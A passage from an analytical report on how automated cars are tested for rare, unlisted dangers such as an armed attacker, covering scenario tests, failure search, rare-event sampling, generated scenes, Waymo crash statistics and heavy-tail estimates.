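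A car may even pass a test without any skill. Li and colleagues describe a car merging at the same constant speed as a vehicle on the main road. If the critical zone extends 5 m either side of the merging point, the two can collide only if their distances from that point differ by 10 m or less. In every other case, a car that ignores the other vehicle will pass. They recommend tests in which the car fails unless it changes its speed. The standing example meets this condition, since a car that carries on will crash, but the condition doesn't ensure that the car reacts to the rifle as well as the obstacle.

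A test can also count a crash against the car when another vehicle caused it. Li and colleagues cite a set of 192 simulated crashes, of which other vehicles caused 151. To avoid this problem, they limit their own method to "nominal" conditions, which exclude malicious attacks. This is reasonable for comparing autopilots at junctions, but it means the method doesn't test how a car responds to a gunman.

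### Other ways to judge

One alternative is to compare the car with a model of a good human driver. According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, uses two such models to represent a careful and competent driver. Testers run the same scenario with the model driver, and if the model avoids a collision, the car should too. This is a fair way to identify avoidable crashes, but *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) points out that the benchmarks cover only three types of scenario. In the recurring example, both the model driver and the car would avoid the collision, so the car would pass again.

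The model also has to drive like a person. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) tested a different published model on 3,279 lane changes by human drivers. The researchers had trained the model on each lane change, but when they put it in the same conditions, it crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases.

In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) want tests to judge all of a car's driving instead of concentrating on collisions. Such tests could include a criterion about threats, but someone would still have to write it.

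For Waymo's rare scenes, trained raters judge the driving directly by choosing three possible paths and scoring each from 0 to 10. Each path starts with 10 points and loses two for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters may deduct more if a path has several faults. Xu and colleagues designed the method partly because existing scores heavily penalise leaving the road, even though this can be reasonable in an emergency.

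A rater who notices the rifle can deduct points from the neat stop for being unsafe, which no collision check would do. But the standard deduction is two points, the same as the swerve loses for crossing the solid line, so both would score 8. A rater who misses the rifle would give the stop 10.

Waymo scores a driving model by comparing its planned path with the three rated ones at 3 and 5 seconds. A path close to a rated one receives the same score, and a path far from all of them receives the minimum of 4. The raters choose from candidates generated by existing software. If none of those candidates reverses away from the gunman, a model that reverses scores 4, the same as one that turns the wrong way at a junction. Nobody in the recorded scene reacts to the planned path either, so the score doesn't account for what the gunman would do if the car reversed.

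The graded score captures something that simpler measures miss. WayNet, an entry in Waymo's public competition, was among the closest to the paths the cars actually drove, but scored well below most other entries under the raters' method. However, human judgements depend on how people see the test. Birchler and colleagues had 50 people judge simulated drives, some through a virtual-reality headset, and found that their judgements could change with the scene's complexity and with whether they could control the car's speed.

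### Do general abilities carry over?

Supporters of scenario testing can reply that the list of scenarios was never meant to be complete. A driving test similarly samples general abilities, such as noticing hazards and giving way, and the examiner assumes they will carry over to other roads and to situations the test didn't include.

Tang and colleagues propose testing automated cars by breaking each scenario into basic functions, each with a deadline: detect an object, recognise what it is, predict its movement, decide and respond. In their case study, the car must detect a vehicle within 0.2 seconds of the start and recognise it as a vehicle within another 0.1 seconds. Checking each deadline is much more informative than a pass or fail for the whole run. In the standing example, it would help to show which of the four failures described earlier had occurred, if the developer can read these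 steps from the system.

The case study shows that testers can write such requirements down, but not that a car that meets them will cope better with situations outside the list. Waymo's experiments provide some indirect support. A driving model that had not trained on the collection's rare scenes scored an average of 7.14 on similar ones, and training on them raised the score only to 7.22. Most of what the model needed had apparently come from outside those scenes. But the scores have a minimum of 4 and are averaged, which hides individual failures, and Waymo already knew how to find these scenes.

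Li and colleagues, however, report that some autopilots passed a test and then failed when the researchers rotated the whole arrangement of vehicles on the map, keeping every distance and speed the same. If an autopilot can't handle the same situation rotated, its ability to handle a double-parked van is unlikely to help it with a gunman.

Researchers could test the supporters' argument directly by scoring several driving systems on their general abilities, then running them on a category of scenes that the developers had never seen, such as people behaving aggressively towards the car. If the systems with the best ability scores also did best on the hidden scenes, the argument would be much stronger. The researchers would still have to decide what counts as a good response in those scenes and include "recognise a threat" among the abilities they score.

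## Can automated search and generated worlds find the cases that nobody listed?

The test scenes discussed so far came from people or recordings. Software can also invent them, by varying a scenario until the car fails, by making rare dangers common in simulation, or by generating new scenes with an AI model. Each method can vary only what its inputs describe, so it could produce the running example only if those inputs can describe it.

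### Searching for failures

Software testers have long used fuzzing, which means feeding a program many altered inputs until it fails. For an automated car, the input is a scenario, and the search needs a score for how close each run came to failure.

AVUnit, an early tool of this kind by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, in *Specification-based Autonomous Driving System Testing*, calculates the score from a written rule. If the rule is to stay at least 0.5 m from every other vehicle, a run whose smallest gap was 3 m scores 2.5. A negative score means that the car broke the rule. The search then resembles animal breeding:

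1. Create 20 random variants of a scenario and run each in the simulator.
2. Score them, and save any that broke the rule.
3. Choose pairs of parents, favouring low scores.
4. Swap some settings within each pair, such as vehicle speeds or weather, and change others at random.
5. Repeat for 25 generations, which makes 520 tests including the original 20.

Zhou and colleagues ran this search five times on each of eight road situations to test Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. They found 19 kinds of issue. In one, Apollo braked too gently in an emergency and hit a vehicle it could have avoided. In another, it overtook in the oncoming lane although a lane in its own direction was empty. Their counts add up to 2,666 failures, compared with 747 from the same number of random tests.

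In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed Apollo's planning code to find 80 possible transitions between driving situations, such as from following a lane to turning at traffic lights. They combined these with 32 behaviours of other vehicles. Their 20,635 tests produced 520 hazardous behaviours, which they traced to 15 root causes. They patched four of these, and the problems those four had caused disappeared. However, the tests covered only about 63% of the decisions in the planning code, and a learned driving policy has no such list of decisions to work through.

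Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead of any failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) let a program control pedestrians at a simulated crosswalk, along with the errors in the car's sensors. At each step the program receives a penalty of log(1 + *M*), where *M* measures how unusual its movements and errors are. The penalty is zero for completely expected behaviour and about 1.4 when *M* is 3. If the run ends without a collision, the penalty is 10,000 plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian. The program therefore scores best by causing a collision through behaviour that is as ordinary as possible. It exploited the fact that the simulated car ignored anyone who was not yet in the road.

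Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, point out that adaptive stress testing tends to find crashes no driver could avoid, and often the same types repeatedly. They found more varied failures by building knowledge about driving into the search. Later work separates out the avoidable cases. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) reports that two learned planners failed in 13% and 18% of its avoidable scenarios on one test platform, compared with 3% and 4% of the scenarios it started from. The "attacker" in these scenarios can be another vehicle that brakes.

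Search over positions and speeds can never produce the rifle in the standing example. AVUnit picks its pedestrians from a list of nine ready-made figures, so a tester would have to add an armed one. Even then, a smooth stop 5 m behind the obstacle would score 4.5, a comfortable pass, so the search would tend to drop that variant and breed from those in which the car nearly hits something. Kim and colleagues also count a car that stays immobile as a failure, so their method might flag the stop, but it would also flag a stop behind a broken-down van.

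AVUnit lets testers write their own rules. If a tester wrote that the car must stay at least 15 m from an armed person, the search would become useful. It might find that the car backs away when the person is 40 m ahead but not when the person is 25 m ahead.

### Making rare events frequent

A search finds failures but does not estimate how often they would happen on the road. Rare-event sampling, also called importance sampling, provides that estimate. The tester alters the simulated traffic to make dangerous events common, then gives each crash a smaller weight to correct for the alteration.

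Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of a course of events *x* in real traffic, and *q*(*x*) its probability in the altered traffic. After *n* simulated drives, the estimated crash rate is

(1/*n*) × the sum, over all drives that crashed, of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*).

*A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) describes this as a loop that draws the starting conditions from the altered distribution, simulates the drive and, if the rare event happens, adds that drive's weight to the total.

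Suppose the car ahead brakes extremely hard on one drive in 100,000, and the tested car crashes on a fifth of those drives and on no others. The true rate is 2 crashes per million drives, so ordinary simulation needs about 5 million drives to produce 10 crashes. The tester instead makes the car ahead brake that hard on half of all drives, and gives each hard-braking drive a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. In 1,000 drives there are about 100 crashes, and the estimate is 100 × 0.00002/1,000, again 2 per million.

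In a 2023 Nature study, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues applied the method to traffic with many vehicles. The hard part is choosing which vehicle should make a dangerous move and when, because almost every moment of driving is uneventful. They trained a neural network to choose, and removed the uneventful moments from its training, which in one experiment cut 99.3% of the time steps. In the resulting traffic, most vehicles drive normally and one occasionally makes a dangerous move.

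On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed on about one in 310 drives in the altered traffic, compared with one in 6.3 million in normal traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed within the precision of the experiment. Estimating the rate to within 30% took about 91,000 drives of 400 m in the altered traffic, compared with 190 million in normal traffic. Feng and colleagues then tested a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks, where 156 and 117 tests were enough, instead of more than 20 million on each track.

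The method gives a correct average only if *q*(*x*) is above zero for every course of events that could lead to a crash. If the altered traffic leaves out a type of crash, the estimate leaves it out too, and the result does not show that anything is missing. In Feng's simulation, a controlled vehicle has 33 possible actions every tenth of a second: 31 rates of acceleration or braking, and a lane change to either side. These actions cannot produce other kinds of events, such as a gunman appearing on the road.

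Feng and colleagues say that testers could add further factors, such as weather, by collecting large amounts of data, but the data have to include the relevant facts. Sensors at junctions in Ann Arbor and Detroit supply data for the simulations of one of the test tracks, according to *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023) from CCAT, a transport research centre that funded the work. The sensors record each road user's category, speed and direction, so a person carrying a rifle would probably appear as a pedestrian.

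A tester could add the gunman by hand and count stopping beside him as a failure, but would then have to supply *p*. Suppose the car responds badly to 60% of simulated gunmen. At the earlier assumed rate of one armed threat per 10 million miles, that is 6 bad responses per 100 million miles, but if threats are ten times rarer, it is 0.6. The estimate is off by the same factor as the guessed rate, although the 60% is worth knowing either way.

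### Asking a language model for scenes

Language models are trained on text about gunmen, tornadoes and escaped animals. If asked what might make it dangerous to stop behind another car, a model may well suggest an armed attacker. The software around the model determines whether that suggestion becomes a test.

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) uses two language models running on a laptop. One writes scenarios as structured text from descriptions of the environment, the system under test and its requirements. The other criticises the scenarios, and the first revises them. After the simulation, ordinary software requests similar scenarios if the tested system succeeded in 45 or fewer of 50 attempts, crashed more than 24 times or reached less than 75% of its targets. Otherwise it requests something different from the recent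 scenarios.

Hodge and colleagues tested a simulated robot in a circular room, not a car. The robot had to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. The team ran it through 512 scenarios from the language models and 512 from each of two random generators. It failed more often and hit more obstacles in the language models' scenarios. It did particularly badly when obstacles were densely clustered near its starting point, and in one such layout it had 144 collisions in 50 attempts.

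The language models mostly generated scenarios with the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles, covered fewer layouts than the random generators, and sometimes exceeded the ten-obstacle limit. Hodge and colleagues therefore see the two approaches as complementary. The scenario format is a more serious limit on finding unlisted cases, because a scenario could contain only tiles and obstacles. A language model could not include a gunman, for example, even if its training data covered them.

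*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the weaknesses of the driving policy. The software monitors a learned policy in simulation and flags moments when it relies on irrelevant parts of the image, is uncertain how to steer or brake, or changes its commands abruptly. A model that handles both images and text then diagnoses what went wrong, and a language model turns the diagnosis into new scenarios. The developers check that these will run and are physically possible, then retrain the policy on them.

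In one case, a car approached in the wrong lane. The policy kept accelerating and braked only when a collision was imminent. After retraining, it released the accelerator and braked early. Do and colleagues compared SPHINX with two earlier generators, ChatScene and LLM-Attacker, on four driving policies. The table gives the average share of test scenes that each policy completed without an infraction, before and after retraining on each generator's scenes.

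| Driving policy | Before | ChatScene | LLM-Attacker | SPHINX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 22% | 42% | 58% | 86% |
| TransFuser | 31% | 50% | 65% | 88% |
| TCP | 37% | 54% | 70% | 93% |
| RAP-ResNet | 31% | 53% | 68% | 92% |

These are large gains, but the test scenes came from the same three generators. The scenes fall into five types: a vehicle cutting in, sudden braking, a parked vehicle pulling out, a collision at a junction and a wrong-way driver. The policies therefore improved on the kinds of scene the generators produce, but the tests give little evidence about other kinds.

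In the standing example, SPHINX might find nothing to diagnose, because a policy that concentrates on the stopped car and brakes smoothly and confidently shows none of the three warning signs. SPHINX also rejects scenes in which other vehicles break traffic rules, so that any failure is the policy's own fault. Do and colleagues say this excludes a vehicle forced to drive the wrong way into oncoming traffic, which is hard to reconcile with the wrong-way drivers among their five types. Applied strictly, the filter would also remove many deliberate attacks, such as one car ramming another.

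Even if the gunman scene got through, someone would still have to define what counts as a pass. Under SPHINX's measure of success, the swerve would presumably count as an infraction, and a car that stayed behind the obstacle would never complete the scene. The developers could also ask the language model for the right response, but they would then have to verify its answer.

### Generated worlds

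A conventional simulator contains only the objects that somebody built for it. A world model is a neural network that generates the scene image by image, responding to what the car does.

In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which it built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. Genie 3 learned from a large and varied collection of videos, so it can depict things that Waymo's cars have never recorded. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data along with the camera images.

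Engineers can control the simulation in three ways. They can change the car's driving actions in a replay of a recorded drive, for instance making it continue where it originally gave way. They can edit the scene layout by placing other road users and changing the road or the traffic lights. They can write prompts that change the weather or the time of day, or create an entire scene. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a person dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo's cameras and lidar would have recorded.

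This method comes closest of those described here to reproducing the running example as a car would meet it. An engineer could ask for an armed person half hidden behind a stopped car and perhaps see the result within minutes. But the engineer has to think of that situation first, and none of Waymo's published examples involves a hostile person. Being able to generate a hazard also doesn't ensure that the car can handle it, as the San Antonio flood showed two months after the announcement.

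Waymo calls the simulations "hyper-realistic" and shows videos of them, but the announcement gives no measurements of how closely they match reality. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) measures this for a different world model. It compares the plans a driving model makes from real camera images with those it makes from the simulation's versions of the same images. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 m, and the decision to go or stop was the same for 99.0% of images.

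That is good evidence for scenes like those in the comparison, but disagreement on one image in a hundred could easily hide a fault that appears in one in a thousand. There is also no real image of the gunman to compare with the generated one. *HanoiWorld* (2026) argues that no single measure captures the quality of a driving world model, and that simulation may under-represent rare behaviour.

Generated images can also lack fine detail. The world model in *Beyond the Benchmark* generates front-camera images 1,280 pixels wide. If such an image covered 120 degrees, the rifle barrel at 40 m would be about a third of a pixel wide, compared with one pixel in the sharper camera assumed earlier. A driving model that missed the rifle might have failed only because the simulator couldn't render it.

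### When the simulator is wrong

Zhou and colleagues' search flagged 4,043 tests as failures, but after checking them by hand, they attributed only 2,666 to Apollo. Some of the others were impossible to pass, for instance because another vehicle was occupying the destination. The simulator also lost traffic-light signals, and its map left gaps between lanes that were too wide for Apollo to change lanes. A search makes such errors more common because it creates new scenarios from any that score badly, including those in which the simulator is at fault.

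The simulated lidar also lagged, showing objects where they had been a moment earlier. To avoid false crashes, Zhou and colleagues bypassed Apollo's perception and gave its planner the exact position of everything. This was reasonable for testing the planner, but it meant their tests could no longer reveal whether Apollo would fail to detect something, such as a weapon.

A pass in simulation can also be misleading. *Cam2Sim* (2026) compares one driving system on a real road, in a standard simulator, and in the same simulator with more realistic images. The change in images alone brought the system's path closer to the one it took on the real road. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a set of unusual driving tests in simulation, explicitly does not claim that its results carry over directly to the road.

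A generated gunman might well be too easy to recognise. A world model asked for an armed person will probably show one holding a rifle in full view, and a car that passes this test may still miss a barrel sticking out from behind a bonnet. The gunman's reactions are also uncertain, because whether he fires, gives chase or does nothing when the car reverses depends on the videos the model learned from, and many of those that show gunmen are probably films.

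*Fail2Drive* reduces the effect of simulator errors by pairing each unusual route with an ordinary one at the same place with the same traffic. Flaws that affect both routes then largely cancel out. The earlier comparison between a rifle and an umbrella works the same way. To test whether the car would respond to a real rifle as it does to a generated one, the developer can repeat the scene on a closed track with an actor, a replica and a parked car.

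## What can millions of driven miles show about events not yet seen?

Driving on public roads has an advantage over every simulated test because a car can meet a situation that nobody thought of. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles with no human driver. A fleet that drives this far will meet some unlisted dangers. How many it has still missed depends on how rare they are, and fairly simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate.

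### How many miles are enough?

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The US death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars had a rate no higher than this, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Google's fleet, the forerunner of Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles.

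The calculation is short. If a car has a chance *F* of failing in any one mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. A clean record rules out, with 95% confidence, any *F* so high that such a record would have less than a 5% chance. The limit is where

(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *F*).

The numerator of this fraction is almost exactly −3, and for a small *F* the denominator is almost exactly −*F*. So with no events in *n* miles, the upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. For 275 million miles, that is 1.09 events per 100 million miles.

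The rule applies only when no events have occurred. After one event the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and after two to 6.3/*n*. Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes more miles than showing that it is no worse. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human rate, a company would need about 11 billion miles for a good chance of demonstrating it. Injuries are far more common, so 161 million miles would be enough to show the same difference in the injury rate.

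"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, concluded that developers could not show their cars were safe through test driving alone before putting them on sale. Waymo has since driven millions of miles, but mostly while carrying paying passengers, so much of the evidence arrived after the decision to put the cars into service.

### The record so far

On 24 September, Waymo (2026) announced its latest results, which cover Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below follow from the percentages and differences the company publishes.

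| Crashes in 271 million miles | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |

The human figures are benchmarks, which estimate how many crashes average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues describe how Waymo's researchers build them from police records and mileage data, matched by vehicle type, road type and location. Matching by location matters because, by Waymo's figures, human drivers have 6.7 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but fewer than 2 in Phoenix.

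Three serious crashes is a small number, and luck could have made it smaller or larger. The 95% confidence interval for the long-run average over this distance runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. If the benchmark of 58 is right, that corresponds to a reduction of between 85% and 99%, which is a large improvement even at the low end.

Waymo has an interest in the result, so an outside check is valuable. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) provides one from IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024 and finds 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The 68% figure is based on 64 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 200, so the uncertainty from chance alone runs from roughly 59% to 75%.

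The results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. IIHS notes that the Austin sample was small because Waymo only began limited driving there in 2024. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and, by its own count, had 84% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. The two figures measure different kinds of crash, but the newer one makes it unlikely that Austin is a real exception.

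### How fair is the comparison?

Police records miss many human crashes, while driverless-car companies must report even small ones. IIHS therefore read the companies' reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes qualified. Another team might have chosen differently. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that this measure may explain the weak San Francisco result.

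Waymo raises its human benchmark to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes nationally that people don't report. The company concedes that this estimate may not fit the cities where it operates. But without the correction, the benchmark would still be about 700 injury crashes, and Waymo's 183 would be 74% below it.

A more basic objection is that the average driver is a poor standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone. Waymo explains that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. If their injury crash rate were half the average, Waymo's would be 64% below theirs.

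Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, add that the average human drives an older car. Automatic emergency braking could make a robotaxi look safer than general traffic even if its computer drove worse than a person would in the same vehicle. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly addressed this problem in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the general population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer equipment apparently explains very little of the gap.

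The choice of comparison can also reverse the result. A 2026 report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of serious and fatal crashes at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Changing Lanes, a newsletter that disputes the report, points out that a single incident makes up a third of the evidence against Waymo. With only three crashes, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4, so the report can't establish whether Waymo's rate is higher or lower than the drivers'.

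*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) appeared before IIHS published its study. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* took the opposite view, but quoted a concession that the analysis would be more credible if it came from someone other than Waymo. On injuries, the evidence now supports The Argument's view, at least for ordinary streets in the cities compared. The benchmarks exclude freeways, and those cities get hardly any snow.

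Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker* dates the first fatal collision involving a fully driverless car to January 2025. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was giving way to a pedestrian, and another driver then hit the rider and fled, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025). CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after the period Waymo's figures cover, a car in Dallas hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane and died.

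Waymo has driven almost exactly the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which assumed no deaths, but its cars have been in two fatal crashes. At the national rate they used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance. Two fatal crashes are compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.2 to 7.2 over the same distance, so Waymo's rate could be far lower than the human rate or more than twice as high. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare deaths separately.

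All of these counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. This is reassuring about Waymo's driving, but it also means that the crash record mostly shows how the cars fare among careless people and contains little about people who mean harm.

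### A good average and one rare case

Suppose Waymo's cars always handled the standing example badly, stopping beside the gunman. At the rate assumed earlier, one armed threat per 10 million miles, they would have done this about 27 times by June 2026. Because none of these stops is a crash, the injury figures would be the same even if every gunman had fired.

Better records would help only a little. If somebody had logged all 27 encounters and the car had responded well each time, we could be 95% confident only that it fails in no more than about 10% of such encounters. If threats are ten times rarer, which seems more likely, there would have been about three encounters, and three good responses would put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at 63%.

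An average can hide a pattern even when every failure causes a crash. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that halve road deaths, but every person they kill is a child getting on or off a school bus. Hardly anyone would accept those cars, despite the much lower total. Waymo's actual school-bus fault caused no known collisions, so it didn't show up in the crash statistics. Koopman expects people to keep judging robotaxis one incident at a time, and thinks it will be years before anyone knows what the totals are at scale.

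### The heavy tail

Rare events are a problem when there are so many kinds that, although each is unlikely, together they happen often. Statisticians call this a heavy tail. Koopman compares it to learning about a lottery from a million tickets, which almost certainly don't include a grand prize winner.

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two hypothetical cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once per million miles and drive a billion test miles. The first car's surprises come in 100 kinds, so it meets each kind about ten times, and its engineers can, with luck, fix them all. The second car's surprises come in 100,000 kinds, and it meets only about 1% of them. Fixing those increases the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

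Waymo's actual mileage, 271 million miles, falls between these extremes. If there were 1,000 kinds of dangerous event, each happening on average once per billion miles, an event of some kind would happen about once per million miles, and Waymo's fleet would have met about 271 events. The chance that a particular kind had not yet occurred would be e^(−0.271), or 0.763, so about 763 of the 1,000 kinds would still be unseen. Over the next 50 million miles, the fleet would meet about 50 more events, about 38 of them of kinds not seen in the first 271 million miles.

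Even if engineers permanently fixed all 237 kinds of event they had seen, the cars would go only about 1.3 million miles between events, which is little improvement. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a 2018 post, concludes that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving, failing and fixing. The car would also have to handle new situations and detect when something unexpected has happened.

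### Estimating what is missing

No developer knows how many kinds of event exist, so the 763 seems impossible to check. A more useful figure is the share of future events that will be of new kinds, which a developer can estimate from the log alone. Good–Turing estimation, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, does this by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events seen.

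In the example, the expected number of kinds seen once is 1,000 × 0.271 × 0.763, or about 207. Dividing this by the 271 events gives 0.76, the same as the true unseen share.

This works because the next event on the road is in much the same position as one removed from the log. A removed event would be new to somebody who had seen all the others exactly when its kind occurred only once, which is true of 207 of the 271 events here. The reasoning doesn't require knowing how many kinds there are or assuming that they are equally common.

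The table applies the method to Koopman's two cars and the one in between, each after 271 million miles and about 271 events.

| Kinds of event | Each happens once per | Kinds still unseen | Kinds seen once | Share of future events from unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 million miles | 7 | 18 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 1 billion miles | 763 | 207 | 76% |
| 100,000 | 100 billion miles | 99,729 | 270 | 99.7% |

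All three cars have the same event rate, so we need the number of one-off events to tell which of them a company has built. Waymo and its competitors could publish this number for their own logs, and readers would learn more from it about unfamiliar situations than from averages over another hundred million miles.

The share of events whose kind has occurred only once can be used to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new kind, but analysts must first decide what counts as a kind. If all 13 freeway events behind Waymo's June recall are classed as "drove into a closed road", no kind occurred only once and the estimate is zero. If every layout of cones is its own kind, the estimate is 100%. It would be sensible to group events that the same repair fixes, though engineers often learn which ones these are only after the repair. When several cars make the same mistake at the same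 roadworks, that should also count as one event.

The estimate also leaves out events that nobody notices, such as a neat stop behind the gunman.

### Does the unseen part matter?

One can fairly reply that nobody needs to encounter every kind of event, because a passenger wants to know the total risk. If the 763 unseen kinds together cause little harm, the car is safe enough even if nobody has listed them. Koopman accepts this much, writing that the question was always whether people can live with the risk that remains, not whether every kind has been caught.

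The statistics support the reply more than the heavy-tail argument suggests. Kinds of crash not yet seen could have occurred in the same 271 million miles as the others, so the upper limit on the total rate already includes them. For serious crashes, that limit is 8.8 in 271 million miles, or 0.03 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. However many kinds of serious crash have yet to occur, their combined rate was probably below 0.03 per million miles, provided that future miles resemble past ones and crashes happen independently. This is a good argument for a passenger choosing a taxi in Phoenix tonight, but a weaker one for anyone responsible for the whole fleet, because both conditions can fail.

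New software breaks the first condition. Waymo's totals combine every release since the service began, because splitting them up would leave too few miles for each. The fleet now drives nearly 4 million miles a week, judging by how much its total has grown since the end of March, when Quartz (2026) reports it was 220 million. By the 3/*n* rule, a new release would need almost four weeks without a serious crash to show that it matched human drivers on such crashes, and about 16 months without a death to show that it matched them on deaths. Until a release has driven that far, Waymo relies on the safety review it carried out beforehand. The release that made its cars drive past school buses was in wide use for about nine weeks.

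The count of relevant miles also starts again in a new city. Neither Los Angeles nor Atlanta has had a serious Waymo crash in these figures, but the Los Angeles record is much stronger evidence of safe driving. Human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes over the 67 million miles Waymo drove in Los Angeles, and an average driver would have almost no chance of avoiding them all. Human drivers would have had about two over Waymo's 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, and an average driver would have a 15% chance of having none. In October 2026, Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, none of which is in the comparison. The Los Angeles record is useful evidence about those cities only to the extent that their streets, weather and driving habits are similar.

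The second condition, independence, is the one most at risk in a fleet where every car has the same driver. Koopman and Widen mention power cuts that darken traffic lights, overloaded phone networks and faulty updates, any of which could affect hundreds of cars at once. A hypothetical fault that occurs once per 500 million miles and causes 100 serious crashes each time would average 0.2 serious crashes per million miles, about the human rate. Yet a fleet that has driven 271 million miles would have a 58% chance of not having encountered it, and until then its record would look excellent. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, therefore say that a developer who argues that unhandled edge cases are rare enough must also account for the possibility that many cars encounter one at the same time.

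People can also deliberately change how often an event happens. RAND's *To Hit the Road, Driverless Cars Must Be Safe, Not Perfect* (2015) asked whether pedestrians would step into traffic once they trusted driverless cars to stop. A robber could also count on the cars stopping, and would need only a parked car to set up this report's running example. If armed threats rose from one per 10 million miles to one per million, Waymo's fleet would encounter about four a week. Its past mileage can't rule out such a rise, because most of those miles were driven before anyone had much reason to study how the cars behave.

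## Can a driving model that reasons about a scene judge an unfamiliar threat?

Past mileage is weak evidence about a new kind of threat, so a car has to judge such a threat the first time it meets one. Some developers expect training on general text and images, as well as driving data, to help. A model trained this way may associate a gun barrel above a bonnet with danger, and associate danger with the need to drive away.

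*INSIGHT* (2025) gives a milder example, in which a model uses general knowledge to infer how a car pulled over by police might move. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) describes a fallen tree blocking the lane. A model could recognise that the next lane is clear and the centre line is broken, and conclude that it should change lanes. The running example needs a longer chain of reasoning, from noticing the rifle to deciding that the danger justifies crossing the solid line, and that reasoning can fail in any of the four ways described earlier.

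### From images to a path

A vision-language-action model takes in images, can describe and reason about the scene in words, and outputs a path. Much of the published research uses Alpamayo, a family of such models from the chip company NVIDIA that anyone can download. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains how it works:

1. The software turns images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a text prompt into one long sequence of tokens, the small units that language models process.
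2. A vision-language model continues the sequence with a short piece of reasoning that links a driving decision to its causes, for instance that the car should slow down because the light ahead is red.
3. A smaller network, the action expert, starts with random numbers and refines them into a path.

To train the action expert, engineers take a recorded path *a* and blend it with random noise *ε*:

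*z* = (1 − *t*)*ε* + *ta*,

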